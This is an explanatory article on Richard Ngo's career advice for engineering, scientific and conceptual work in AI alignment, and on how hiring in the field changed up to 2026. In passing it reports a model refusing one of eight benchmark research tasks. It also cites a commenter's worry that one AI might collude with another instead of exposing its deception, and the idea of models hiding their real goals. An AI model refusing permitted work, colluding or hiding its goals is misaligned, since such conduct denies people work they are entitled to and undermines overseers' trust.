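# Richard Ngo's career advice on engineering, scientific and conceptual work in AI alignment

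## The 2022 course document and its four research skills

Richard Ngo is an AI safety researcher who has worked at the leading AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. In a 2022 document for an introductory course and a May 2023 blog post, he gave advice to people who want to work on AI alignment (the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The two texts can be read as describing three kinds of work, though Ngo did not set out three routes under those names. Engineers build the software and the models, scientists choose the questions and run the experiments, and conceptual researchers work on ideas and arguments. The closest match to this division in the 2022 document is a list of four skills by another researcher, Adam Gleave.

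Ngo gave his students Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition covers only what an AI is trying to do, so an AI that does it badly can still be aligned. Researchers in the field worry mainly about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Ngo described AGI to Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022) as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, though he granted that this was not very precise.

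A research engineer mainly turns research ideas into working code, models and experiments. A research scientist mainly chooses research questions, designs experiments and interprets the results. Conceptual research is work on ideas, arguments and framings that have not yet become code, experiments or theorems. Ngo has done a good deal of conceptual research. He told Filan that it felt like bungee jumping, because he would go as high as he could into abstraction, drop down to touch the ground, and carry what he found there as far back up as he could.

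Ngo's own career moved from engineering towards conceptual work. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for The 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2022, Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge and became a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team. He then spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, about the analogy between the development of AI and the evolution of human intelligence. He left the PhD in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI. Ngo told Wiblin that he had kept looking for the biggest gap in the field. At first the gap seemed technical, but he found much less clarity than he expected about what the problem was, and turned to clarifying it.

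EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, online. Dewi Erwan was in charge of the program and Ngo of the curriculum. When Ngo (2021) invited people to the next round in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the most recent one had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants met weekly in groups of four to six to discuss the readings, then spent several weeks on a project. In 2021 the last week of reading covered only AI governance. For 2022 Ngo added careers to that week and made "Careers in alignment" a thirty-minute core reading. The course did not try to teach programming or machine learning, so participants turned from the arguments about alignment to the skills they would need only in that week.

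### Gleave's four skills

Ngo compiled most of *Careers in Alignment* from existing writing. Part 1 is an excerpt from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*. That guide is dated July 2020, but Gleave must have edited it later, since it mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. In 2020, Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley who had interviewed research engineering candidates and taken part in PhD admissions. He now heads FAR.AI, a safety research institute he co-founded.

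Gleave distinguishes four skills and gives them letters:

- **A, software engineering:** infrastructure, and the environments in which models learn or face tests.
- **B, machine-learning implementation:** turning a research idea into a working model.
- **C, research direction:** coming up with good ideas and designing experiments.
- **D, theory:** building good abstractions and reasoning mathematically.

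Debate, a proposal on Ngo's syllabus in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, draws on all four skills. Working out the assumptions under which honest arguments should win takes D. Deciding which questions, judges and comparisons would test the idea fairly takes C. Training the debaters takes B, and building the software that runs thousands of debates and stores the results takes A.

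Gleave matches the skills to job titles, though he warns that the match is approximate. Research engineers have a lot of B and some A. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks, need to be competent at both B and C, in varying proportions. Researchers in most other branches of machine learning need C with some D. Theorists rely mainly on D. His examples of theoretical work are computational learning theory, which studies mathematically what a learner can achieve with limited data, and the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies goals, reasoning and decisions in formal terms.

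The skills take very different amounts of time to learn. Gleave writes that people with a strong background in A can typically pick up B, although the style of development is very different and takes some getting used to. This is partly because a faulty training program often runs to the end without an error and produces a model that is worse than it should be. Gleave expects the switch to be easier for people who have done numerical programming, have an aptitude for applied mathematics and are used to messy codebases. C and D tend to take much longer, and people learn them by working with experienced researchers in a PhD program or an industrial lab.

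Gleave does not explain the gap, but Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) explains much of it in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide on Ngo's reading list. A beginner can practise B by replicating a published paper, knowing in advance that the algorithm works and what good performance looks like. A beginner choosing a research question has no such known result to check against. Theory has especially poor feedback loops, and Rogers-Smith thinks it is easy to get lost in work that does nothing for alignment.

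Gleave reports that the field was short of both experienced researchers and research engineers. Most of the industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred additional researchers, but would rather hire a great research engineer than an average researcher. This is hearsay from an unstated number of conversations, and the slight preference for researchers still applies to someone who could be equally good at either role. Gleave advises giving personal fit (what one is good at and enjoys) more weight than the small difference in demand.

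Ngo's excerpt leaves out Gleave's later caution about software engineers who work on infrastructure and tools. They speed up research across a whole company, which is good at a company devoted to beneficial AI, close to neutral at one that mostly builds applications, and possibly harmful at one working towards AGI without a strong commitment to safety. The caution applies most to A, because better infrastructure is equally useful for alignment research and for capabilities research, which makes systems more able whatever their goals.

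A and B roughly correspond to engineering work, C to scientific work and D to conceptual work. A deep-learning scientist needs B as well as C, so scientific work involves a fair amount of engineering. D matches conceptual work even less closely, because Gleave means the kind of theory done in mathematics and computer science departments. Rogers-Smith distinguishes such mathematical work, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or a new framework, from conceptual work, which uses mathematics as one tool among others and whose arguments are rarely conclusive. His central example of conceptual work is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, on how a system can learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Such work needs good abstractions, which are half of D, and good ideas, which Gleave puts under C. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) would advise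 junior researchers not to rely on conceptual work alone.

### The reading list and the next steps

Part 2 of the document lists eleven readings, none of them only about theory, and Ngo asks participants to choose two or three. He ordered them from those for people with less programming or machine-learning experience to those for people with more research experience. The list opens with a guide to learning to code and two pieces on engineering for AI safety. It then covers policy careers, forming one's own views about safety, and PhD applications. It ends with Jacob Steinhardt on doing research under uncertainty and Chris Olah's exercises in research taste, the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing.

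The engineering pieces are encouraging to people who already write software. In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Catherine Olsson explains that some engineering jobs on safety teams need no machine-learning experience, and suggests being able to pass a Google software engineering interview as a benchmark.

Part 3 gives Ngo's own advice on the reader's career. He asks readers to set a timer for five or ten minutes and note how the readings apply to them. When in doubt, he says, they should build skills first, even if that means less direct impact in the early years, because the work of more skilled researchers is much more valuable. But they should feel confident that they won't drift away from their present intentions. Rogers-Smith also fears that people will spend a couple of years building skills and never switch to the most valuable alignment work, since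 they can easily persuade themselves that their current job is already helping.

Ngo also calls machine learning and alignment "unusually meritocratic", meaning that skilled people can do very well in them without credentials. The other guides support this for engineers, but only partly for scientists. Gleave encourages most people who want to do research to take a PhD, and notes that many organisations still insist on one. DeepMind required research scientists to have one in 2022. Rogers-Smith's guide does point to ten people without PhDs who were leading research and clearly deserved funding, so a doctorate was not essential for scientists, but it still mattered.

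Ngo closes with default next steps. He does not sort them by reader, though they sort easily enough:

- **Someone who cannot yet program** starts with a course in Python, or applies to a coding bootcamp.
- **A programmer new to machine learning** takes a course, by default fast.ai's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, and then replicates some papers. Ngo suggests starting with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, before trying reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards.
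- **Someone aiming at research** applies for internships, for residencies (temporary training posts at industrial labs) and for PhDs. Most internships will be in mainstream machine learning, and Ngo says these should be the main focus. For PhDs he names groups open to alignment students, among them Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge.

The suggestions for everyone include writing about alignment, for instance in informal reviews of papers, and applying for funding. Apart from the PhD, there is little else for aspiring theorists. The course's separate list of project ideas adds a set of mathematical exercises by Scott Garrabrant for people interested in agent foundations.

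### From skills to jobs

Rogers-Smith discusses much of the same material as Gleave but organizes it by job. He took most of his scheme from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), which divides the people who do alignment research into leads, who set the direction, and helpers, who carry out projects. Rogers-Smith calls the helpers contributors, and he divides each role's work into theoretical and empirical (where researchers learn from actual models).

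| Job type | Main task | PhD | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead, theoretical | Propose and lead projects that consist largely of thinking and writing | Helpful | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste; strong knowledge of alignment |
| Research contributor, theoretical | Work on such projects under a lead | Not stated | Not stated |
| Research lead, empirical | Propose and lead projects on current machine-learning systems | Not strictly necessary, but most have one | Strong research taste and knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming |
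| Research contributor, empirical | Carry out projects that others propose | Unnecessary | Strong programming; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment |
| Professor | Lead an agenda, supervise students, teach | Necessary | Strong research taste and knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication |
| Software engineer | Build frameworks for large models; tidy codebases so that experiments run faster | Not stated | Strong software engineering already in hand |

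Rogers-Smith's scheme shows who decides what to work on. In Gleave's terms, an empirical lead and an empirical contributor differ only in their proportions of B and C, but their employers expect different things of them. DeepMind marked this difference with job titles. Research scientists had to propose and lead projects, while research engineers could do so if they persuaded a manager and collaborators. OpenAI and Anthropic called everybody a "Member of Technical Staff". Rogers-Smith thought the boundary between the roles was disappearing there, partly because those companies cared less about PhDs as a signal and partly because their research relied more on engineering at scale than on novel directions.

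The job list also shows that theoretical contributor posts were rare. As of May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of them only at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's small non-profit. A student who learns from Gleave's list that D is her strength would not learn from it that almost nobody was hiring juniors for that skill, or that she would probably have to lead her own research from early on, often on a grant. Engineers could apply to employers and measure themselves against published hiring tests. DeepMind, for example, was probably interested in interviewing anyone with matching interests who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Rogers-Smith apologised for not really knowing how to test one's fit for theory, and suggested spending about fifty hours reading on a topic and another fifty trying to say something new about it.

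Gleave's list has the advantage that it shows beginners what to practise and does not go out of date when an organisation stops hiring. The course's organisers nevertheless came to favour the guide to jobs. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that took over the course from the Cambridge group, later made an "Alignment careers guide", written by Rogers-Smith with minor updates by Adam Jones, the leading item in its careers unit, *Unit 9*. It moved Ngo's compilation to the optional resources.

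## The 2023 post on becoming an alignment researcher

Ngo published *AGI safety career advice* on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 2 May 2023 to record what he usually told people who asked him for advice. Unlike the 2022 compilation, it is all his own writing, and it is much more opinionated, especially about conceptual research. Ngo assumes the reader already thinks AGI safety is the best way to have a large impact, and gives his views on how to choose a job, how to become a researcher and which research is worth doing.

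### Fit and feedback

Ngo thinks people should choose between research, engineering, operations, politics and other kinds of work mainly by personal fit. The difference between a great and a mediocre fit, he writes, "swamps" other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in AGI safety. Gleave had made a similar but much narrower claim, about researchers and research engineers only. Ngo gives no evidence for his beyond his own judgement. It makes most sense alongside his view that research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the value. In such a field, going from average to excellent increases a person's impact more than swapping one average job for another.

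People often don't know what they would be good at, so Ngo advises them to look for work with fast feedback. He suggests doing something concrete and seeing how quickly they make progress, rather than only reading and learning. With enough experience, they may feel frustrated that everyone else is missing the point or doing the work badly. Ngo felt this about the question of what the best argument is that AGI will be misaligned. Others feel it about a skill, such as being conscientious enough to go through all the obvious steps. His explanation is that people judge what is normal by their own abilities, so those who are excellent at something seldom feel that they are.

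The feeling is not a very reliable guide, and progress on a project is a better test. A few top researchers who commented on a draft told Ngo they had never had the feeling, and plenty of people who are wrong do have it. In the LessWrong comments on *AGI safety career advice*, an interpretability researcher recognised the feeling but found it much clearer when advising others than in their own work, where they easily fell into doubt.

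Ngo expects that few people will be very good at something they don't enjoy. He advises those few to carry on until even a string of successes doesn't excite them, and then probably change direction. He also warns against looking only at advertised jobs. A friend of his had held four jobs at four top alignment organisations, and none of the jobs existed until she wrote to suggest that they hire someone with her skills.

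### Mentors, practice and failure

For people with little research experience, Ngo's main advice is to find the best mentor they can, because the field has too few mentors. Most of the best researchers don't work on alignment, so the best mentor may be a professor or an industrial researcher in some other part of machine learning. But a PhD takes long enough, and AGI may come soon enough, that Ngo advises PhD students to make sure their supervisor would be excited about some kind of alignment-relevant research.

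He acknowledges that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advises anyone who wants to try this to choose research with fast feedback. One LessWrong commenter had left a job, spent six months learning and begun independent research. The commenter expected people working alone to drift towards small-scale empirical projects with good existing tools, once they realised how hard it is to work without feedback. The commenter also suspected that people are more productive in organisations, and admitted having no strong evidence yet that the independent work had mattered.

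Ngo also thinks that, with few exceptions, the best research in machine learning and alignment involves a lot of hands-on work with neural networks. He advises even people who prefer theory to plan on working with models regularly and to learn the coding they need for it.

They can begin at once. People from physics and mathematics often expect to spend a long time on theoretical foundations, as they would in their own subjects, but Ngo considers deep learning a much shallower field. First-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research in it, and coding skill matters much more. Most of the ideas about alignment can wait as well. For people who have already decided on alignment research and are not yet machine-learning researchers, Ngo generally ranks practice in empirical research above the curriculum that he himself designed. He recommends, roughly in this order:

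1. MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for people interested in alignment
2. ARENA, a similar training programme for alignment research engineers
3. Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum
4. Neel Nanda's guide to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs internally
5. Replicating papers

Ngo still recommends replication, as he did in 2022, but he replaces fast.ai's general course with five training resources aimed at alignment researchers. All five teach people to implement algorithms, debug code and experiments, and interpret results. He then suggests that beginners try to improve on a technique they have just reproduced. Engineering practice starts to become scientific work at this step, because the beginner has to decide what would count as an improvement and how to test it.

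A reader called Denis, who had learned FORTRAN at college and taken one online course in Python, asked how this fitted with Ngo's praise for people who can get things done in large organisations, since few of them also train models. Ngo replied that organisational skill matters more for influencing AI companies, while coding matters more for alignment research. He added that people should worry less about credibility and more about having the skills.

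His last piece of general advice is to expect failure, since most projects and most research directions won't succeed. He advises researchers to look hard for the core intuition for why a direction would work before joining it, because mathematics or complicated algorithms can hide the lack of one. For debate, the intuition is roughly that a person can judge an argument more easily when an able opponent points out its flaws. A beginner can ask whether that would still be true if both debaters were far cleverer than the judge.

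### What Ngo says about conceptual research

Ngo had met many junior researchers who wanted to do conceptual research. He tells them to assume that it is "useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they will have to write the code or prove the theorems themselves. Senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on work may be able to think mostly about high-level solutions, but he thinks juniors who plan to start that way will predictably end up doing work that isn't useful.

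He does not explain why juniors must do the converting themselves, but two reasons seem likely. Experienced researchers are scarce and have ideas of their own to test, so few will spend months on a beginner's essay. Much of the thinking also happens during the conversion. Someone who believes that models "hide their real goals" can write about it at length without deciding what a hidden goal is. To test it, she has to choose a model, a behaviour and a measurement, and she may find that her idea is too vague to settle these choices.

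The warning applies to conceptual work as a final product, such as an essay that only proposes a new way of thinking about an AI's goals. Ngo still wants juniors to think conceptually about their own projects. He describes the search for a direction's core intuitions as a type of conceptual research that guides empirical or theoretical work and is not itself an output. The warning also doesn't apply to alignment theory, his name for the search for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI, when it produces theorems. Other people can check a theorem, although it may turn out to be irrelevant to real systems.

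Threat modelling, which means working out how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, is harder to classify. It usually produces neither code nor theorems, and Ngo calls it the main exception. His wording has become harsher since the post appeared. That day Lizka, who curated it for the EA Forum, quoted the original passage in the comments on *AGI safety career advice*. In that passage, Ngo excused threat modelling "since it forces a different type of concreteness". A good threat model does have to specify what the AI does, how it does it and why nobody stops it. In the current text Ngo keeps the exception but adds that most threat modelling is not concrete enough to be useful. The change makes it much harder for a junior researcher to read the passage as permission to do threat modelling instead of experiments.

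Ngo's exception for threat modelling has to be broad. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Rogers-Smith's central example of conceptual work, contains no experiments or theorems, and many alignment researchers have built on it. It can count as threat modelling because it describes a way for training to go wrong. If it does not count, Ngo's rule is too strong as he states it.

On the EA Forum, Nanda wrote that the passage seemed "strongly true". Lizka was inclined to agree, partly because of the argument about feedback, but had no relevant experience and remembered hearing someone defend roughly the opposite. Ngo expected "more rationalist-type people" to disagree, and thought they heavily overestimated this kind of conceptual research. Arthur Conmy knew of no writing that directly contradicted Ngo, but pointed to a series of posts that criticised most empirical approaches and was more open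 to conceptual ones. Nobody in the thread gave evidence about how junior conceptual researchers had fared, so the claim rests on the judgement of Ngo and a few others. Nanda, who agreed most strongly, works on experiments.

### The directions he recommends

Ngo considers three research directions the most promising and lists three more as important but less central. He states the necessary skills only for alignment theory. The skills in the other rows of the table are inferred from what the work involves.

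| Direction | Place in Ngo's list | Aim | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Main | Use more powerful models to produce better reward signals for training | Engineering with large models; designing experiments, often with human judges |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Main | Understand how networks function internally | Coding; linear algebra; careful experiments, often on small models |
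| Alignment theory | Main | Find formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI | Exceptional mathematics; deep understanding of machine-learning theory; nuanced philosophical intuitions |
| Evaluations | Secondary | Measure how dangerous or misaligned models are | Software engineering; designing simple, repeatable tests |
| Unrestricted adversarial training | Secondary | Generate inputs on which misaligned systems will misbehave | Machine-learning implementation; perhaps interpretability |
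| Threat modelling | Secondary | Understand and forecast how AGI might lead to catastrophe | Concrete argument; knowledge of how people train and deploy AI |

Four of the six are mostly engineering and experiments. Of the main directions, Ngo thinks interpretability is much easier to do outside an industrial lab than scalable oversight, which matters to a beginner who doesn't work at one.

Ngo takes seriously the worry that scalable oversight might simply make AI more capable. He answers it with a distinction from a paper on AI-written critiques by William Saunders and colleagues. A model that writes a faulty program may correctly classify it as faulty when asked, yet be unable to explain the fault. If researchers close the gap between what the model writes and what it can recognise as good, they get better programs, which could be good or bad depending on one's other views. Ngo says that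 closing the gap between what it can recognise and what it can correctly explain should definitely count as progress in alignment, because it gives people reasons they can understand.

He is much less hopeful about alignment theory, and does not expect any of the directions he lists to work out. They include Paul Christiano's attempt to formalise heuristic arguments, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and several projects by Scott Garrabrant. He backs them because they address problems so fundamental that even partial success could be a big deal. He also argues that scientific knowledge is highly interconnected. The motions of the stars once seemed to have nothing to do with events on earth, and nobody could have guessed how much of biology would follow from the beaks of finches. The hard part is often asking the right question. Much of the work of inventing game theory, for instance,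 was asking what the optimal strategy is in a precisely defined two-player game.

These examples show that seemingly remote theory can prove useful, but not how often, since Ngo picked them from the successes. His argument is a better reason for the field to support a few theorists than for any particular beginner to become one, because each theorist will probably fail but the field gains a lot if one succeeds. Ngo later turned to agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory.

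The other half of the post covers governance. Ngo advises beginners to become expert in one topic, such as how to detect data centres, before attempting broader strategy. He thinks people in the field overrate analysis and underrate concrete proposals, and he makes a similar complaint about conceptual research.

### Debate and natural abstractions

The longest dispute in the LessWrong comments was about debate, the method that Ngo most often recommends within scalable oversight. One commenter objected that debate doesn't address the hard part of alignment. Researchers reward the debaters for winning, but a trained system may not be aiming to win, and the rules of debate don't make it do so. The commenter thought a new researcher would benefit mainly by studying debate for a while, working out which assumptions it needs, noticing that these are the difficult part, and working on them instead.

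Another participant suggested training one AI to use interpretability tools to expose deception by another. The critic replied that this assumes the first AI is robustly trying to expose deception and won't cooperate with the second, neither of which researchers knew how to ensure.

The main defence, most likely Ngo's own, was that such arguments concern the limit of very capable systems, while debate only has to work until AI can automate alignment research. An aligned AI could then align its successor: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." The critic accepted that this was the relevant range, but answered that nobody knew how far researchers could push debate before it became dangerous and that, as far as the critic knew, no work on debate was likely to show this.

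The critic was right that a method that works for a while is much less useful if nobody can tell when it will stop working. But advising beginners to leave debate and work on its foundations sends them to the kind of work where Ngo thinks they are most likely to get lost. A junior researcher who trains debaters at least learns to run experiments, and can look for where the method fails in existing models.

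The other objection was about the research directions Ngo advises against. He names cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Stuart Russell's approach, in which an AI learns what a person wants while acting on their behalf), work that relies on AI systems caring only about the immediate next step, and John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth's hypothesis is that many different minds, human and artificial, learn similar simplified descriptions of the world. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction but not its individual hairs, and the same would hold for creatures with many other goals. If AI systems share human concepts, people should find it easier to understand their internals and specify their goals.

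Ngo had originally written that he had seen compelling critiques of these directions' core intuitions and no compelling defences. A commenter on LessWrong checked the two critiques he cited for natural abstractions and found that both approved of the core intuitions and objected to other things. Jenner and colleagues call abstractions "an important direction for alignment" but criticise Wentworth's results so far. For example, his theorems describe what information survives at infinite distance, but the speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing beside it even though it doesn't matter to anyone in another galaxy. He had also developed the theory to test the hypothesis, but had run no major tests almost two years after announcing the project. The other critic had independently pursued the same hope at MIRI and also objected to the mathematics.

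Ngo answered, "Good point. Will edit." He now describes the three directions, still including natural abstractions, as ones he thinks are "overrated by many newcomers to the field". The commenter had gone further, suggesting that natural abstractions might be a better than average choice for incoming researchers. That doesn't follow, because a direction with a sound intuition, weak mathematics and long-delayed experiments may suit a strong theorist but gives a beginner little of the fast feedback that Ngo recommends.

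The theory Ngo recommends is also hard to separate from the theory he thinks overrated. According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic. The outputs it lists include a paper co-written by Garrabrant, whose work Ngo recommended, and Leon Lang, one of the critics he cited.

### A mathematics graduate's first year

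Suppose a mathematics graduate with little programming experience wants to do conceptual research and is especially drawn to the natural abstractions hypothesis. Ngo gives no timetable, but she can tell from his advice what order to do most things in.

She already knows more mathematics than she needs, so she starts with coding instead of spending the autumn on learning theory. Once she can program, she applies to MLAB or ARENA, or works through Hilton's curriculum by herself, and then moves on to Nanda's guide. Meanwhile she looks for a mentor, asking professors in mainstream machine learning as well as alignment researchers. If one of them offers her a PhD place, she finds out before accepting whether the supervisor would welcome an alignment-relevant project.

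She can keep her idea if she turns it into something she can test. One version of the hypothesis implies that separate networks trained on the same task should learn the same internal representations. Jenner and colleagues report that Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested something close to this in 2023. They trained networks on group composition, where the task is to output the product of two elements of a mathematical group. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

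This would be a good paper for her to replicate because she knows group theory, the networks are small, and she can check her code against a published result. She could then write down what the hypothesis predicts for a different group or network size, and test it. She would choose experiments based on her conceptual interest and use the results to revise the concept. An essay on whether minds share abstractions would take less time, but Ngo would expect little from it.

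By the end of the year she has some evidence about her fit. If she made quick progress and liked the work, she can carry on with interpretability. If she was much better at the proofs than at the experiments and enjoyed them more, she can try alignment theory, preferably with a mentor and on a problem where she could prove something. Ngo would still want her to keep working with models and warn her that the direction she chooses will probably fail.

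## How demand for the three kinds of work changed from 2023 to 2026

Ngo's advice depends on four claims about the field: good mentors are scarce, coding is the main skill to learn first, skill matters more than credentials, and newcomers can start quickly. The claim about mentors has held up best. Coding is still necessary, but it sets candidates apart less now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Employers do look beyond credentials, but they rely mostly on recommendations from people they trust. Newcomers can still start doing research quickly, but they may need years to get a job.

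### The class of 2022

The most direct evidence about newcomers comes from Ngo's own course. The organisers of the 2022 round received 450 applications and offered 342 places. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (21 June 2024), BlueDot Impact reported what those 342 people went on to do. The organisers judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety when they got their places. They then looked for evidence of such work on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They counted 123 people working roughly full time on AI safety, or about 36% (they reported 37%).

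Of the 105 additional people in the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot says only that the course got them there sooner and made them more effective. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, so by its estimate the course redirected at most about 6% of the class.

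Even that figure is hard to check without a comparison group. AI safety was growing fast, and some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. BlueDot gives no figures for the 108 or so applicants who got no offer, who would have made a useful comparison even though they were presumably weaker candidates on average. The organisers did not keep reliable records of who attended or did the readings, so they could not check whether the most diligent participants were the most likely to enter the field. The total also combines engineers, scientists and conceptual researchers.

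The follow-up shows that many people from a motivated and screened group were working in the field about two years later, but it is a poor guide to a newcomer's chances in 2026. BlueDot says on the page for its course *Technical AI Safety* that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. That is under a tenth, though the courses have changed and some of these people will have finished only recently.

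### Mentors and the people employers want

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS drew on 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. MATS is a fellowship programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Based on the interviews, MATS distinguished three types of researcher. Iterators are strong experimenters who make quick progress on an existing research agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

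| Type | Nearest kind of work | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Engineering and scientific | First choice of safety teams at large AI companies and of organisations with fewer than ten staff | Still strongly preferred for technical research, but employers expect AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Conceptual, and the agenda-setting part of scientific work | Listed only for independent research, behind Iterators | Most technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years |
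| Amplifier | None of the three | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

The types do not exactly match the three kinds of work. An Iterator needs both of Gleave's middle skills, implementing models and designing experiments. A research engineer is usually an Iterator who leans towards implementing models. A Connector may well be an experimenter who has found a new way to study models. Amplifiers fit none of the three kinds, but Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting them was the easiest gain for anyone trying to build up the field.

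Teichman's interviews strongly support what Ngo wrote about mentors. Even organisations with money to hire could not absorb the talented juniors who applied, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of supervision drops. The exceptions were some large organisations, which had people who could supervise but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* also attributes the difficulty of getting these jobs to a shortage of managers.

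Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also benefits if readers conclude that fellowships like its own are an important way into the field. But employers' reports that they lack supervisors seem more credible, because the shortage isn't especially flattering to them. It also explains why jobs can be scarce while organizations in the field keep asking for more people.

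The shortage also changes what a beginner needs from a mentor. Employers who lack the capacity to supervise a weak hire rely most on references from people who have worked with the candidate and whose standards they know. One employer dismissed ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Ngo had suggested that the best mentor might be a professor in another area of machine learning. Such a professor may still be the best teacher, but alignment employers will give more weight to a reference from an alignment researcher.

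### Credentials and the time it takes to enter

This evidence partly supports Ngo's claim that the field is unusually meritocratic. The employers Teichman spoke to cared more about direct experience of working with someone than about credentials, interviews or even publications. That helps a good engineer without a degree who has already worked with the right people, but it is much less help to an equally good engineer whom nobody in the field knows. The programmes where people get to know each other are also competitive to get into.

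As in Rogers-Smith's guide, PhDs matter mainly for people who want to lead research, although 80,000 Hours notes that contributors to empirical work can sometimes come to lead it without one. Theory still offers the fewest openings, and its few contributor posts are probably mostly in universities, many of them for PhD students. As one path, 80,000 Hours suggests leading empirical research first and moving into theory later, which fits Ngo's warning to juniors about starting with high-level ideas.

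80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It thinks strong software engineers can apply for some roles immediately, but warns that others may need several years to build their skills. Parts of the review date from about 2023, before the number of applicants grew so much. Beginners now compete with people who have long careers behind them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making "deliberate and substantial efforts" to enter the field.

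This is all consistent with Ngo's narrower point that a beginner can start experimenting without years of theory. But employers want to know whether someone can work independently, and some told Teichman that a three-month fellowship was often too short to find out. Others wanted four-week trials, to screen four or five times as many people. A short trial would suit someone who already works independently, but would give a beginner little time to learn how.

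### The value of coding when AI writes the code

80,000 Hours agrees with Ngo that programming matters much more than mathematics for most beginners, and advises even future research leads to become very good software engineers. It quotes an Anthropic hiring manager who would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. A finished feature is now much weaker evidence of an applicant's skill because, according to MATS, teams are moving towards AI agents that implement entire features by themselves.

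MATS describes the change since then as an automation paradox. Senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors, because they can see when the generated code is badly designed and tell the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research directions, exercise judgement and direct AI systems.

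The likely effects differ across Gleave's four skills. Machine-learning implementation probably loses the most value as a separate skill, since an agent can now do much of the work of turning a written idea into a running model. Routine software engineering also loses value, but the ability to find one's way around a huge codebase does not. People who build safety research into products at the frontier companies need senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, and the companies fill many of these jobs internally. Research direction gains the most value. The effect on theory is harder to judge, because MATS's interviews were mainly about people who run experiments or manage those who do.

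Research on debate illustrates the change. In 2022 a beginner might have spent months building the software and training the debaters. An agent can now write most of that code, but it may accidentally give the judge a hint about the right answer, which will make the results look excellent. Somebody has to be suspicious of those results and know where in the code to look for the mistake. Coding is therefore still a prerequisite, and MATS's interviewees still valued bootcamp-style training for the same reason. Replicating a paper is also still good practice, though it no longer impresses employers much.

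The trouble for juniors is that they used to learn judgement on the job while doing the execution work that AI is taking over.

### Can AI supply the judgement too?

If code takes little effort to write, the main constraint on research becomes the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results, so scientific skill should become more valuable. But this holds only as long as AI is worse than people at making those decisions.

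In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this part of research with eight open-ended machine-learning tasks they wrote, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The AI or human under test described each experiment in words, and the same separate AI always wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

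The score measured efficiency, so a model that needed ten hours of computing to match a result the expert reached in twenty counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven tasks, having refused an eighth. An attempt cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, was doubling only about every 15 months.

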